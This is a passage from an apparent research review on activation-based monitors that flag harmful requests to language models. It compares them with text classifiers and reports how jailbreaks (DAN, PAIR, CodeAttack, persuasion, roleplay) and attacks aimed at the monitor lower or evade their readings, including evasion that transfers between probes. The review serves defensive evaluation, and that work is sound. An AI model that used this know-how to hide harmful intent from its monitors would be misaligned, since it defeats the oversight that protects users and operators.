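All of these requests had got past the model's refusals, so any that Latent Guard missed were successful attacks that went undetected. Latent Guard caught nearly all the attacks that added an automatically generated string to the request. It did less well on persuasion attacks, which rephrase the request with arguments for answering it. Some of these produced activations closer to those of harmless requests than to those of harmful ones. A persuasive prompt can therefore change the harmfulness reading itself, which steering away from refusal generally did not do.

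The last column covers harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered without a jailbreak. Latent Guard missed more than 40% of them. Some refusal failures may happen because the model never represents the request as harmful, which would leave a monitor with little to detect.

Latent Guard still outperformed Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that reads the text, on persuasion attacks against all three models. Llama Guard 3 caught 0% to 17.8% of them. But Latent Guard's threshold was not set to keep false alarms low. Among harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, Latent Guard flagged none for Llama 2, 8.4% for Qwen2 and 21.5% for Llama 3.

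Chua and colleagues measured both signals for three well-known jailbreaks. DAN asks the model to play an unrestricted character, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and CodeAttack hides it in computer code. The results for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B show three different patterns:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness before the reply | Refusal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
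|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | High | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A monitor that looks for harmfulness in the request could catch DAN but would probably miss PAIR and CodeAttack. Reading more layers would not help much, since PAIR pushed the harmfulness signal below its level for harmless requests at nearly every layer, and CodeAttack kept it near zero throughout. A monitor of the refusal signal might catch PAIR, because that signal was high for PAIR requests. Oddly, the model answered them anyway, so the refusal direction evidently does not determine by itself whether a model refuses.

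Both signals returned while the model wrote its answers. Replies to DAN and PAIR looked much like other harmful replies, so a monitor that reads the reply could catch attacks that hide harm in the request. Replies to CodeAttack were only moderately distinguishable from harmless ones.

These patterns are less general than the table suggests. In Qwen2.5-7B, successful DAN and PAIR prompts kept moderate to high levels of both signals before the reply, and only CodeAttack prompts looked harmless. Chua and colleagues also compared average signals, measured for each attack at the reply token where the signals peaked. In real use, that token isn't known in advance, and a monitor has to keep false alarms low at all the others.

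Roleplay gets a closer look from Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and put both inside the same roleplay prompt. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives a difference δ. If r₀ is the same difference without the roleplay, then

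retained signal = (δ·r₀) / ‖r₀‖²

A result of 1 means roleplay left this part of the difference unchanged. If r₀ is (3, 4) and δ is (1.5, 2), the result is 0.5.

In tests on three model families, this signal stayed strong at the tokens of the request when roleplay stopped the model from refusing. It weakened at the template tokens that introduce the reply, more so when the model answered than when it still refused. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed some of the internal changes that roleplay had caused at those template tokens, the model began to refuse again. So in these attacks, as with DAN, the model still represents the harm, but that information has less influence on the start of the reply. A monitor placed on the request would get a stronger signal than one placed at the last template token.

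Jailbreaks seem to lower the harmfulness reading mainly when they change the wording of the request. Roleplay and added strings leave the request visible, and the reading usually stays high. PAIR and persuasion reword the request, CodeAttack disguises it, and the reading often drops. Prompt templates are a partial exception, because they leave the request visible but got past Latent Guard nearly half the time on Qwen2. Steering also leaves the request visible, which is one reason to expect a harmfulness monitor to do better against steering than against a skilful rewrite.

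### Which signal an attack has to change

An attack defeats an activation monitor by changing the signal at the layer and tokens the monitor reads. Removing refusal does this only if the monitor's direction overlaps with the refusal direction, or if the layers between the intervention and the monitor make the monitor's score depend on refusal. A monitor at the last template token is the most exposed, and this is where the losses in Llorente-Saguer's test were largest.

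A harmfulness monitor is vulnerable to changes in the harmfulness signal, which may be concentrated in very few directions. When Llorente-Saguer removed the harmfulness direction itself from the recorded activations and fitted a new one, the average AUROC fell to 0.598. In the two Qwen models it was 0.516 and 0.540, little better than guessing. These are very small models, and the test covers only one layer and one way of combining tokens, but in that setup retraining the probe would not have restored the monitor's performance.

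Suppressing refusal and hiding the harm may not be separate tasks for an attacker. If the harmfulness signal helps to cause refusal, weakening that signal could also reduce refusal. Reblitz-Richardson found some evidence of this by replacing activations from a harmful request with those from its harmless counterpart, which reduced the refusal signal in OLMo and Qwen. In Llama, this worked only in the earlier layers, after which refusal seemed to be already determined. Chua and colleagues cite a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Zhang and Sun that intervenes on harm detection as well as refusal.

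An attacker who gets past a monitor that reads the request still needs the model to write the harmful text. Chua and colleagues found that even CodeAttack, which made the request look harmless, did not make the reply look entirely harmless.

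## Whether a monitor knows more than the model's own refusal

A monitor adds protection only if it flags harmful requests that the model would have answered. Models refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, so a monitor that detects only the model's tendency to refuse can do well in an ordinary test. If steering or a jailbreak suppresses that tendency, the model answers the request and the monitor fails to flag it.

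### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tried to measure how far monitors depend on refusal. (This is a different team from the Mishra, Khashabi and Liu who compared steering with prompts.) They treat a monitor's score as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The judgment combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The plan is a quantity that rises with the model's probability of refusing. A monitor is called faithful to the extent that its score depends more on the judgment than on the plan.

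For example, two monitors might both have a threshold of 0.5 and score a harmful request with a judgment of 1 and a plan of 0.9. The first weights the judgment by a = 0.9 and the plan by b = 0.1, so its score is 0.99. The second has the weights reversed, and its score is 0.91. Both raise an alarm, so a test on requests like this would hardly distinguish them. If an attacker lowers the plan to 0.1 without changing the judgment, the first monitor's score falls only to 0.91, but the second's falls to 0.19 and it misses the request.

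Nobody can read a and b directly off a real monitor, because the model forms both the judgment and the plan from the same request. The monitor's accuracy isn't enough to determine them either, because even a monitor that reads the plan can catch more than the model refuses. Its score also picks up requests that the model came close to refusing.

### Requests on which two models disagree

The main test that Mishra and colleagues use compares two models, A and B, on the requests that one refused and the other answered. π_AB is the probability that A's monitor scores a request that A refused above one that A answered. π_BA is the same probability for B's monitor and B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

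Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Here is an invented example with four requests:

| Request | Refused by | Text classifier | A's monitor | B's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | A | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | B | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The text classifier takes only the words of the request as input, so it gives the same score whichever model receives it. There are four ways to pair a request that A refused with one that B refused. The classifier scores A's request higher in three of them, so π_AB is 0.75. It scores B's request higher in the fourth, so π_BA is 0.25, and Π is zero.

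This holds for any score that ignores the model's own behaviour. A pair that counts in favour of π_AB counts against π_BA, because the scores are the same and only the labels are swapped. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1, even if one model refuses more often than the other or every model is more likely to refuse some requests than others.

The two activation monitors in the table give different scores to the same request, and each monitor's scores follow its own model's decisions. A's monitor ranks both of A's refusals above both of A's answers, so π_AB is 1. B's monitor ranks three of four refusal-answer pairs correctly, so Π is 0.75.

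For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated Π for each model's own probability of starting its reply with a typical refusal word. This probability is about as close to a pure plan as one can measure. Its Π was 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another, well below 1 partly because the refusal labels were noisy. A Π of zero does not prove that a monitor is faithful, because Π misses any part of the plan that all the models share.

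### What the two reading positions contain

Mishra and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 38 readers, which are methods for turning an activation into a harm score. Half of the readers use the activation at the last token of the instruction, and half use the one at the last template token before the reply. The readers include Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and refusal directions.

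On familiar kinds of prompt, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The harder test used 2,248 existing requests, reworded to suggest the wrong class. They comprised 1,712 harmful requests in slang, with a persuasive justification or inside a jailbreak, and 536 harmless requests inside the same kind of jailbreak or with violent-sounding words. The models refused about 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The team set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

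The table gives medians over the 15 models. The classifiers were trained on 2,000 examples per class, except for Latent Guard, which used its original 200 examples, and Llama Guard 3, which its developers had already trained.

| Detector | What it reads | Π | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Last instruction token | 0.05 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe | Last instruction token | 0.09 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
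| Small neural network | Last instruction token | 0.09 | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| Latent Guard | Last template token | 0.42 | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Text | 0 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | Text | 0 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0 | 0.81 | 39.5% |

The readings at the last instruction token depend little on refusal, with a Π between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 readers. This supports, on many more models, the distinction that Zhao and colleagues drew between the two positions. A small dependence remains, and in six models Latent Guard still gave higher scores to the harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused.

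Independence didn't make Latent Guard accurate, however. The word-frequency classifier, which counts words and pairs of words and gives more weight to rare ones, ranked prompts by harmfulness better than the original Latent Guard did in every model. Some of that advantage could come from its larger training set, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 examples per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65. At the threshold that Mishra and colleagues used, though, both caught about 24% of the harmful prompts when trained on equal data, fewer than the models refused by themselves.

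The linear probe did about as well overall as a sentence-embedding classifier, which uses a separate small model to turn the text into a vector. The probe was clearly better only on requests with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and it was ahead in all 15 models. So activations at this position contain useful information that the text classifier missed, but the probe needed thousands of labelled examples to find it.

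### The gain just before the reply

Moving the original Latent Guard to the last template token raised its detection rate to a median of 44% across models, compared with 32% for refusal. Mishra and colleagues also calculated the gain over refusal for each model separately and found a median of 7.4 percentage points. Latent Guard was clearly ahead of refusal in 12 models and clearly behind in none.

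Latent Guard's Π of 0.42 is close to that of the models' own refusal probability, so most of what it detects is probably the model's plan to refuse. Ordinary refusal directions at the same token caught 40% to 45% of the harmful prompts, about as many as Latent Guard. A linear probe at this token also got worse with more training on harm labels, which should have improved it if it were detecting a judgment of harm. With 100 examples per class, the probe beat refusal by 8.2 points and had a Π of 0.25. With 2,000, it fell 2.5 points behind refusal and its Π dropped to 0.12.

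The same pattern appeared across all 38 readers. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain over refusal of at most 3 points, and those with a Π of 0.25 or more gained 4 to 10 points. No reader had a Π between those values. In the layer-by-layer results for Latent Guard, the gain over refusal began about halfway through the model, where dependence on refusal also began to rise.

Much of the apparent gain may come from how the researchers counted refusals. They looked for stock phrases, so a refusal in other words counted as an answer. In a check of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals without a stock phrase.

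That check covered answers in general, not just the ones that Latent Guard flagged. The team also read the openings of 12 flagged replies, and three or four complied outright. The template reading therefore catches some real failures of refusal, but the study can't show how many.

The two positions gave different results on one harmless prompt, in which the user asked for synonyms of "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm at the instruction token but not at the template token. Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and Latent Guard raised a false alarm only at the template token, matching the model's mistake.

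The matched comparison measures how well a monitor would do in place of refusal. An operator would run both, so the more important measure is the share of harmful prompts answered by the model that the monitor catches. By the study's labels, template readings caught 15% to 20% of these prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 19%, and Jev, a commercial classifier that reads only text, caught 52%. The text evidently contained signs of harm that most of the other detectors missed, but it is hard to say why Jev did better because its developer has not published its size or training data.

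### Why Latent Guard did better in its original tests

These results seem to contradict Zhao and colleagues, whose Latent Guard often matched or beat Llama Guard 3, most clearly on persuasion attacks. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 was better in every model and caught about 17 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than the original Latent Guard at the instruction token.

The two teams measured different things. Zhao and colleagues counted how many successful attacks each classifier flagged at its own fixed threshold, so a classifier that flags more of everything does well. They checked for false alarms on harmless requests that contained alarming words and that the models had wrongly refused, but not on harmless requests written like jailbreaks.

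Llama Guard 3's fixed threshold also put it at a disadvantage. When Mishra and colleagues added persuasive framing to requests it had flagged in plain form, it flagged only 11% of them. Its AUROC hardly changed, because the framed requests mostly still scored above harmless ones, even though most no longer reached the threshold. Setting thresholds to give equal false-alarm rates removes this disadvantage.

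With its fixed threshold of zero, Latent Guard's error rates vary widely between models. On harmful and harmless requests with the same kind of jailbreak wrapping, it missed 11% of the harmful ones in Gemma-3-12B but flagged 79% of the harmless ones. In Qwen3-32B, it missed 80% and flagged 3%. The two error rates sum to between 0.78 and 0.96 across the 15 models, compared with 1 for random guessing and 0.50 for Llama Guard 3.

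Mishra and colleagues also reproduced the more encouraging result. When they set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, a linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive and 79% of the jailbreak-style harmful prompts that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts. An operator might accept the lower threshold if harmless users rarely write prompts like these. Zhao and colleagues warn that their detector can fail on examples unlike its training data.

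### Requests that the model and the monitor both miss

A monitor can fail on the same requests as the model without reading the model's plan. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness while keeping the intent the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a less explicit version, and two automated graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of these.

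Karne set every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary chats. These are the results for the indirect versions:

| Monitor | Reads | AUROC | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Activations | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
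| Qwen3Guard | Text | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | Text | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |

Every monitor flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of about 3 for the activation monitors and 1.1 to 6.4 for the text classifiers. An AUROC above 0.9 did not reveal this difference. The linear probe missed about 270 of the 340 indirect requests that the model answered, or roughly 40% of the whole set.

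The text classifiers had no access to Gemma's activations, so their gap can't come from reading its plan. Karne attributes the gap to models and monitors both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. In Gemma, the harmfulness reading at the last instruction token fell as the wording became softer, even though the intent stayed the same. Mishra and colleagues found that readings at this position depend little on refusal. A monitor can therefore be independent of the model's decision and still miss the same softly worded harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

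Karne tested this explanation by steering one of the classifiers, Qwen3Guard, along a direction for explicitness, computed as the average difference between the activations for blunt and indirect versions of requests. With this direction added to its activations and the text unchanged, Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. A direction computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the classifier was reacting strongly to bluntness itself. This was one intervention on one classifier, and it doesn't rule out other information about harm elsewhere in the activations.

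### Trigger words, sentence patterns and topics

Explicitness is one of several cues that a probe can learn instead of harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections but fell sharply on new collections. For example, the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 42% on one new harmful collection and 29% on another. A probe on Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful prompts in a new collection, so whatever cue it had learned led it to classify them all as harmless.

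The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose again to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts containing words such as "kill". The models themselves classified plain harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly when asked directly, which suggests that the errors come more from what the probes learned than from what the models can recognise.

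In an exploratory post, Maruyama and Pace informally tested harm directions in Olmo 3 7B. Near the start of training, when the model could hardly have learned what harm is, the directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9. Changing the vocabulary of the test prompts lowered this to between 0.6 and 0.8. By the end of training, the AUROC was high on the reworded prompts too, so the trained model's activations contained more than word cues.

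Topic causes a similar problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same subject, like deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. Probes trained on broad collections had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones (69 of 70 for Llama 3.1 8B).

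These probes rarely flagged the harmless prompts with alarming words that Wang and colleagues' probes had wrongly flagged, so single words probably don't explain the problem here. Within a pair, the harmful request usually scored higher, but scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well. Training on matched pairs largely solved the problem in the three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but probes trained on the broader data had not learned to use it.

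### From rewording to steering

None of these studies steered the target model while a monitor read its activations. Mishra and colleagues' rewritten prompts came from existing collections or from changes to harmless requests, and nobody optimised them against the monitors. The results therefore show how well monitors work on unfamiliar wording, but are only indirect evidence about attacks that change activations.

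These results suggest why removing refusal weakened monitors so much at the last template token in Llorente-Saguer's test, since a reading there mostly reflects the model's plan. But Π measures differences between unaltered models, so it can't show how much steering would weaken a reading at the instruction. Mishra and colleagues also tested readings only at two single tokens, so their conclusion may not apply to monitors that pool many tokens or read the reply, as the Google and Anthropic systems do.

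## What happens when the attacker targets the monitor

The rewritten prompts in those studies were unfamiliar to the monitors, but nobody had chosen them because a monitor missed them, as an adaptive attacker would. If a monitor catches 99% of all wordings of a harmful request, an attacker who can check 100 unrelated wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the monitor misses, and the attacker needs only one. Aremu and colleagues point out that attackers with their own copy of a monitor can check wordings offline, where the provider never sees the failed attempts.

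### A probe that stopped almost nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two linear probes on Vicuna-7B, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. They set each probe to block 1% of general instructions and compared them with an 8-billion-parameter text classifier. The attackers knew which safeguard they faced. The last column gives the share of 300 attempts, three for each of 100 requests, that got a harmful reply past the safeguard.

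| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests blocked | Attack prompts blocked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 0% | 73% |
| Early-layer probe | 21% | 0% | 75% |
| Text classifier | 98% | 96% | 3% |

The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests and none of the 300 attack prompts. A slightly lower threshold would not have caught any of the attacks, because the highest-scoring one scored −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2. Even at −5.2, the probe blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the same benchmark.

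The early-layer probe was a poor detector even before the attack, because it had largely learned to recognise topics. Its AUROC was 0.643 for separating harmful requests from harmless ones, compared with 0.866 for separating one collection of harmless requests from another.

Attackers hardly needed to target the middle-layer probe. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried each set of attack prompts against the other safeguards. Prompts made for the unprotected model succeeded 76% of the time without the probe and 75% with it. The probe therefore probably failed more because the wording was unfamiliar than because the prompts were skilfully evasive, although these two figures come from a single run of 100 prompts.

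On Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more reliably, a probe at the middle layer blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but the unprotected model had given a harmful reply to only one of those 48. In a larger test, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts and barely changed which ones got a harmful reply. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so its block rate greatly overstated the protection it gave.

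### Detection on ordinary and targeted attacks

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four existing detectors against attackers with full access to both the model and the detector. Three read activations. HiddenDetect compares the activation at the prompt's last token with a refusal direction, SaP checks whether an activation lies inside a learned "safe" region, and HSF applies a small neural network to the final-layer activations of the last few tokens. The fourth, GradSafe, uses the model's gradients.

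The team set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts, then tested the detectors on 500 attack prompts and 500 harmless ones. The first column shows how often the detectors caught what appear to be ordinary versions of the same type of attack.

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught | Targeted attacks caught, Llama 2 | Targeted attacks caught, Vicuna | Undetected success, Llama 2 | Undetected success, Vicuna |
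|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |

On ordinary attacks, HiddenDetect was the best of the four detectors and HSF was by far the worst. On targeted attacks against Llama 2, HSF did best. HiddenDetect caught almost none of them, even though it flagged 9% of harmless prompts instead of the intended 5%. An operator who chose a detector by its results on ordinary attacks would have picked the one with the highest undetected success rate on Llama 2. These results show that the order can reverse, but four detectors are too few to show that it usually does.

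HiddenDetect's weakness makes sense because it compares activations with a refusal direction. A jailbreak has to stop the model from refusing, and weakening the refusal signal helps the attacker do this and also lowers HiddenDetect's score. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because SaP and HSF don't compare activations with a refusal direction, and both detected no attacks on Vicuna.

The undetected success rates are less certain than the detection rates. Zhang and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of attacks missed, which assumes that success and detection are unrelated. On Llama 2, this assumption hardly matters for HiddenDetect, whose true rate must lie between 77% and 81%, but the rate for HSF could be anywhere from 39% to 67%. The team ran these tests to motivate its own detector, but the attackers had full access to that detector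 too.

### Evasion that does not reach a text classifier

Researchers have reported near-perfect detection of ordinary prompt injections. Probes can detect these injections by relying on features of the conversation other than the injection itself. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* divides these features into position, length and formatting. It does not study adaptive attacks.

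In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor against attacks that targeted it. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer-service assistant and tried to make it abandon that role. A linear probe at layer 24 of 36 had an AUROC of 0.993, even though they deliberately included words typical of attacks in the harmless queries. The probe also caught every attack when they disguised the text in each of five simple ways. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its detection rate fell from 100% on plain attacks to 47.5% on attacks that targeted the probe.

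An existing text classifier was much less accurate to begin with (AUROC 0.709), but its detection rate hardly changed under the attack that misled the probe, falling from 62.5% to 60%. The attack didn't target the classifier, so this doesn't show that the classifier is harder to evade.

Wen and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used to calculate these rates. All four rates are multiples of one fortieth, so the test may have used as few as 40 prompts. With 40 prompts, the text classifier's change would amount to one prompt and the probe's to 21. The probe's fall would still be far too large to attribute to chance.

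Alotaibi and Ahmed found the same pattern with harmful requests. Of 100 prompts made to get past their middle-layer probe, only two got a harmful reply past the text classifier. The classifier did little to stop a second kind of attack, which succeeded in 22% of attempts with no safeguard and 19% with the classifier. This attack was weaker overall than the first, but the first got a harmful reply past the classifier in only 3% of attempts, despite trying about 30 times as many prompts.

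### Evasion that carries over to another probe

Keeping a probe's weights secret may not help much. Aremu and colleagues studied attackers who could not query the deployed monitor and used a similar one instead. For an activation probe on Qwen2.5-7B, the attackers used another probe, trained independently. For two text classifiers, they used a smaller version of one of them. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each monitor missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

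| Monitor | Attack ignores the monitor | Attack targets the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |

The probe went from the best of the three to the worst. Aremu and colleagues explain this by saying that retraining a probe produces much the same direction each time, so a prompt that gets past one probe will often get past another. Targeting the stand-in did not help attackers against the text classifiers, but those already missed most harmful replies.

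These text classifiers did far worse than the one Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, probably partly because of the threshold. Aremu and colleagues allowed 1% false alarms. With Alotaibi and Ahmed's classifier, 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts went unanswered, including the 8% that Vicuna refused by itself. A monitor that blocks so many harmless prompts will also catch more attacks of any kind.

If two monitors tend to miss the same attacks, running both adds little protection. Alotaibi and Ahmed guarded Vicuna with both of their probes and let the attackers target the pair. The attacks succeeded 75% of the time, slightly more than the 73% against the middle-layer probe alone. The expected rate, based on separate tests of the two probes, was 67%.

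### The early case for activation monitors

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, claimed that simple probes withstand adversarial pressure better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker has, and that probes and text classifiers make uncorrelated errors. These results cast doubt on or qualify both claims.

The first claim doesn't hold in general. In Aremu and colleagues' study, the probe did better than the text classifiers when the attack didn't take it into account, but worse once the attack targeted a similar probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the text classifier did far better than either probe against one kind of attack and only slightly better against another. Kramár and colleagues, whose work informed Google's deployed probes, write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce" the success rate of adaptive attacks.

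The claim about errors has held up better. Tests by Wen and colleagues and by Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that a text classifier can catch much of what a probe misses, but Karne's tests on softly worded requests show that both can miss the same requests.

An operator benefits from this difference only if the text classifier checks the requests that the probe misses. On the attacked prompts in the study by Wen and colleagues, the probe caught 47.5% and the text classifier caught 60%. If both check every prompt and either can raise the alarm, together they catch at least 60%, with up to 10% false alarms. In a cascade where the classifier checks only what the probe flags and must confirm it, they catch at most 47.5%. Anthropic's probe-first system is a cascade of this kind, although its probe flags far more exchanges than the system finally refuses.

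This study does not show that either arrangement can withstand an attacker who targets both parts at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed did let attackers target all seven of their safeguards together, including the text classifier and both probes. On Vicuna, 2.3% of attempts got through, compared with 3% for the text classifier alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. The full set also refused 83% of harmless prompts.

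### What evasion costs the attacker

An attacker who has to evade a monitor as well as manipulate the model has fewer prompts to choose from, so evasion could make the attack weaker. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks could reduce detection to zero, but that some probe designs were harder to evade and that evasion worsened the model's performance on a complex task.

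Attack success rates show little of this effect. On Vicuna, the attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed aimed at the middle-layer probe succeeded about as often as attacks on the unprotected model, though the comparison slightly favours the attackers, who had a larger budget against the protected model. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, attack success before detection ranged from 57% to 81% on Llama 2 and from 81% to 92% on Vicuna, depending on the detector the attacker had to evade. Success was lowest against GradSafe on both models, which suggests that some detectors restrict an attacker more than others.

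These rates count each reply as either harmful or not, so a vague or partly wrong set of instructions can count the same as an accurate one. Evading the monitor could therefore make the attacker's answers worse without changing the attack success rate. This loss of quality would matter most for requests that are hard to answer well.

### Prompts and steering as different tests

All the adaptive attackers in these studies used prompts. A prompt can change activations from the first layer onwards, but the attacker has to find text that produces the right change. Steering lets an attacker change activations directly, but only at the layers they control.

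Neither kind of test can therefore replace the other. Steering doesn't change a monitor's score if the monitor reads the request at a layer before the steering begins, even if the monitor is easy to fool with prompts. A monitor that withstands every known prompt attack might still fail when someone steers at or before its layer.

Few studies appear to have steered a model directly while a monitor read its activations. The tests on abliterated models are similar, but the people who edited those models were trying to remove refusal and had no monitor to evade.

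*The Model's Tell* (2026) describes a more direct test, for attacks that try to make a model reveal protected text. It uses 1,024 attack inputs and 1,024 harmless ones, and applies the same steering when it records a probe's score and when the model writes its reply. Measuring undetected success requires recording both outcomes under the same steering. But the steering direction comes from the difference between attacks that leaked the text and attacks that did not, so the test can show how the probe responds when steering changes the model's behaviour, but not how well it would work against someone who steers to mislead it.

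The gap extends to defences that use steering. Mitra proposed steering a model towards refusal while a probe checks its replies and blocks harmful ones. Mitra trained the probe on unsteered activations and did not measure how steering affected it, so an operator who adopted the design would have to test whether the probe still works with steering on.

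## Ways to make monitors harder to defeat

Several of the monitors that failed against targeted prompts relied on a single layer or a single direction, so an attacker had only one reading to change. The most direct remedy is to check many readings at once. A change that lowers one reading may then leave another high or make the overall pattern unusual.

### Following a request through the layers

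Zhang and colleagues broke four existing detectors with targeted attacks, and designed their own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK). It records which reference prompts a new request resembles at each layer. An operator needs 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, but no examples of jailbreaks.

At every layer, MTK measures the distance from the request's last-token activation to all 1,600 references and sorts them from nearest to farthest. It then takes the positions of the ten nearest harmless references and averages them:

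r_l = average position of the ten nearest harmless references at layer l

If the ten nearest references are all harmless, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and r_l is 5.5. If all 800 harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, r_l is 805.5. The toy model has only four reference prompts, so we can use the single nearest harmless one. The new request at (5, 2.5) is closest to harmful D, followed by harmless B, harmful C and harmless A. The nearest harmless reference is second, so the rank is 2.

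A 32-layer model gives a list of 32 such numbers. Harmless requests usually have low numbers throughout. For jailbreaks, the numbers tend to rise and fall from layer to layer, because the request looks harmful at some layers and harmless at others. An isolation forest, trained only on the lists for harmless prompts, scores how unusual a new list is. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual list takes fewer splits to separate from the rest.

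On ordinary attacks, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 on each of four models. It also did much better than the earlier detectors against attackers who knew how it worked:

| Model | Attack success before detection | Attacks caught | Undetected success, estimated | Undetected success, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 76% | 17% | 24% |
| Vicuna 7B | 88% | 85% | 13% | 15% |

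The estimates again assume that success and detection are unrelated. The last column doesn't rely on that assumption, and MTK still does far better there than the other four detectors, whose estimated rates were 48% to 92%.

It is hard to say how much of this would survive a better attack. Ranks change in jumps, so the attackers could not optimise against them directly and had to use smoother approximations. If those approximations were poor, the results partly reflect how hard MTK is to attack with current methods, rather than how well it separates harmful from harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tried three approximations on Llama 2 and estimated undetected success rates of at most 19%. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a harmful request among harmless neighbours at every layer.

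Another limitation is that the targeted tests used a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, which would mean about 50,000 per million requests. In a test on ordinary attacks that add a generated string of text, MTK caught 93% of them at that false-alarm rate, 74% at 1% and only 19% at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues do not report MTK's results against targeted attacks at the lower rates.

MTK's performance also depends on its reference prompts. When the harmless and harmful references came from other collections, its AUROC on Llama 2 ranged from 0.82 to 0.93. MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, probably in part because a quarter of its standard harmless references are prompts of this kind, taken from the same benchmark as the test prompts. But the references are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding similar prompts to the training data of seven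 other detectors often made them miss more attacks.

### Combining layers with different blind spots

Liu, He and colleagues take a simpler approach in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*. They train a small probe at every layer and test all of the probes on many rewordings of harmful prompts. Probes at different layers miss different rewordings. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, probes at the early layers still detected harmful prompts with extra text at the front, but those at the deeper layers often did not.

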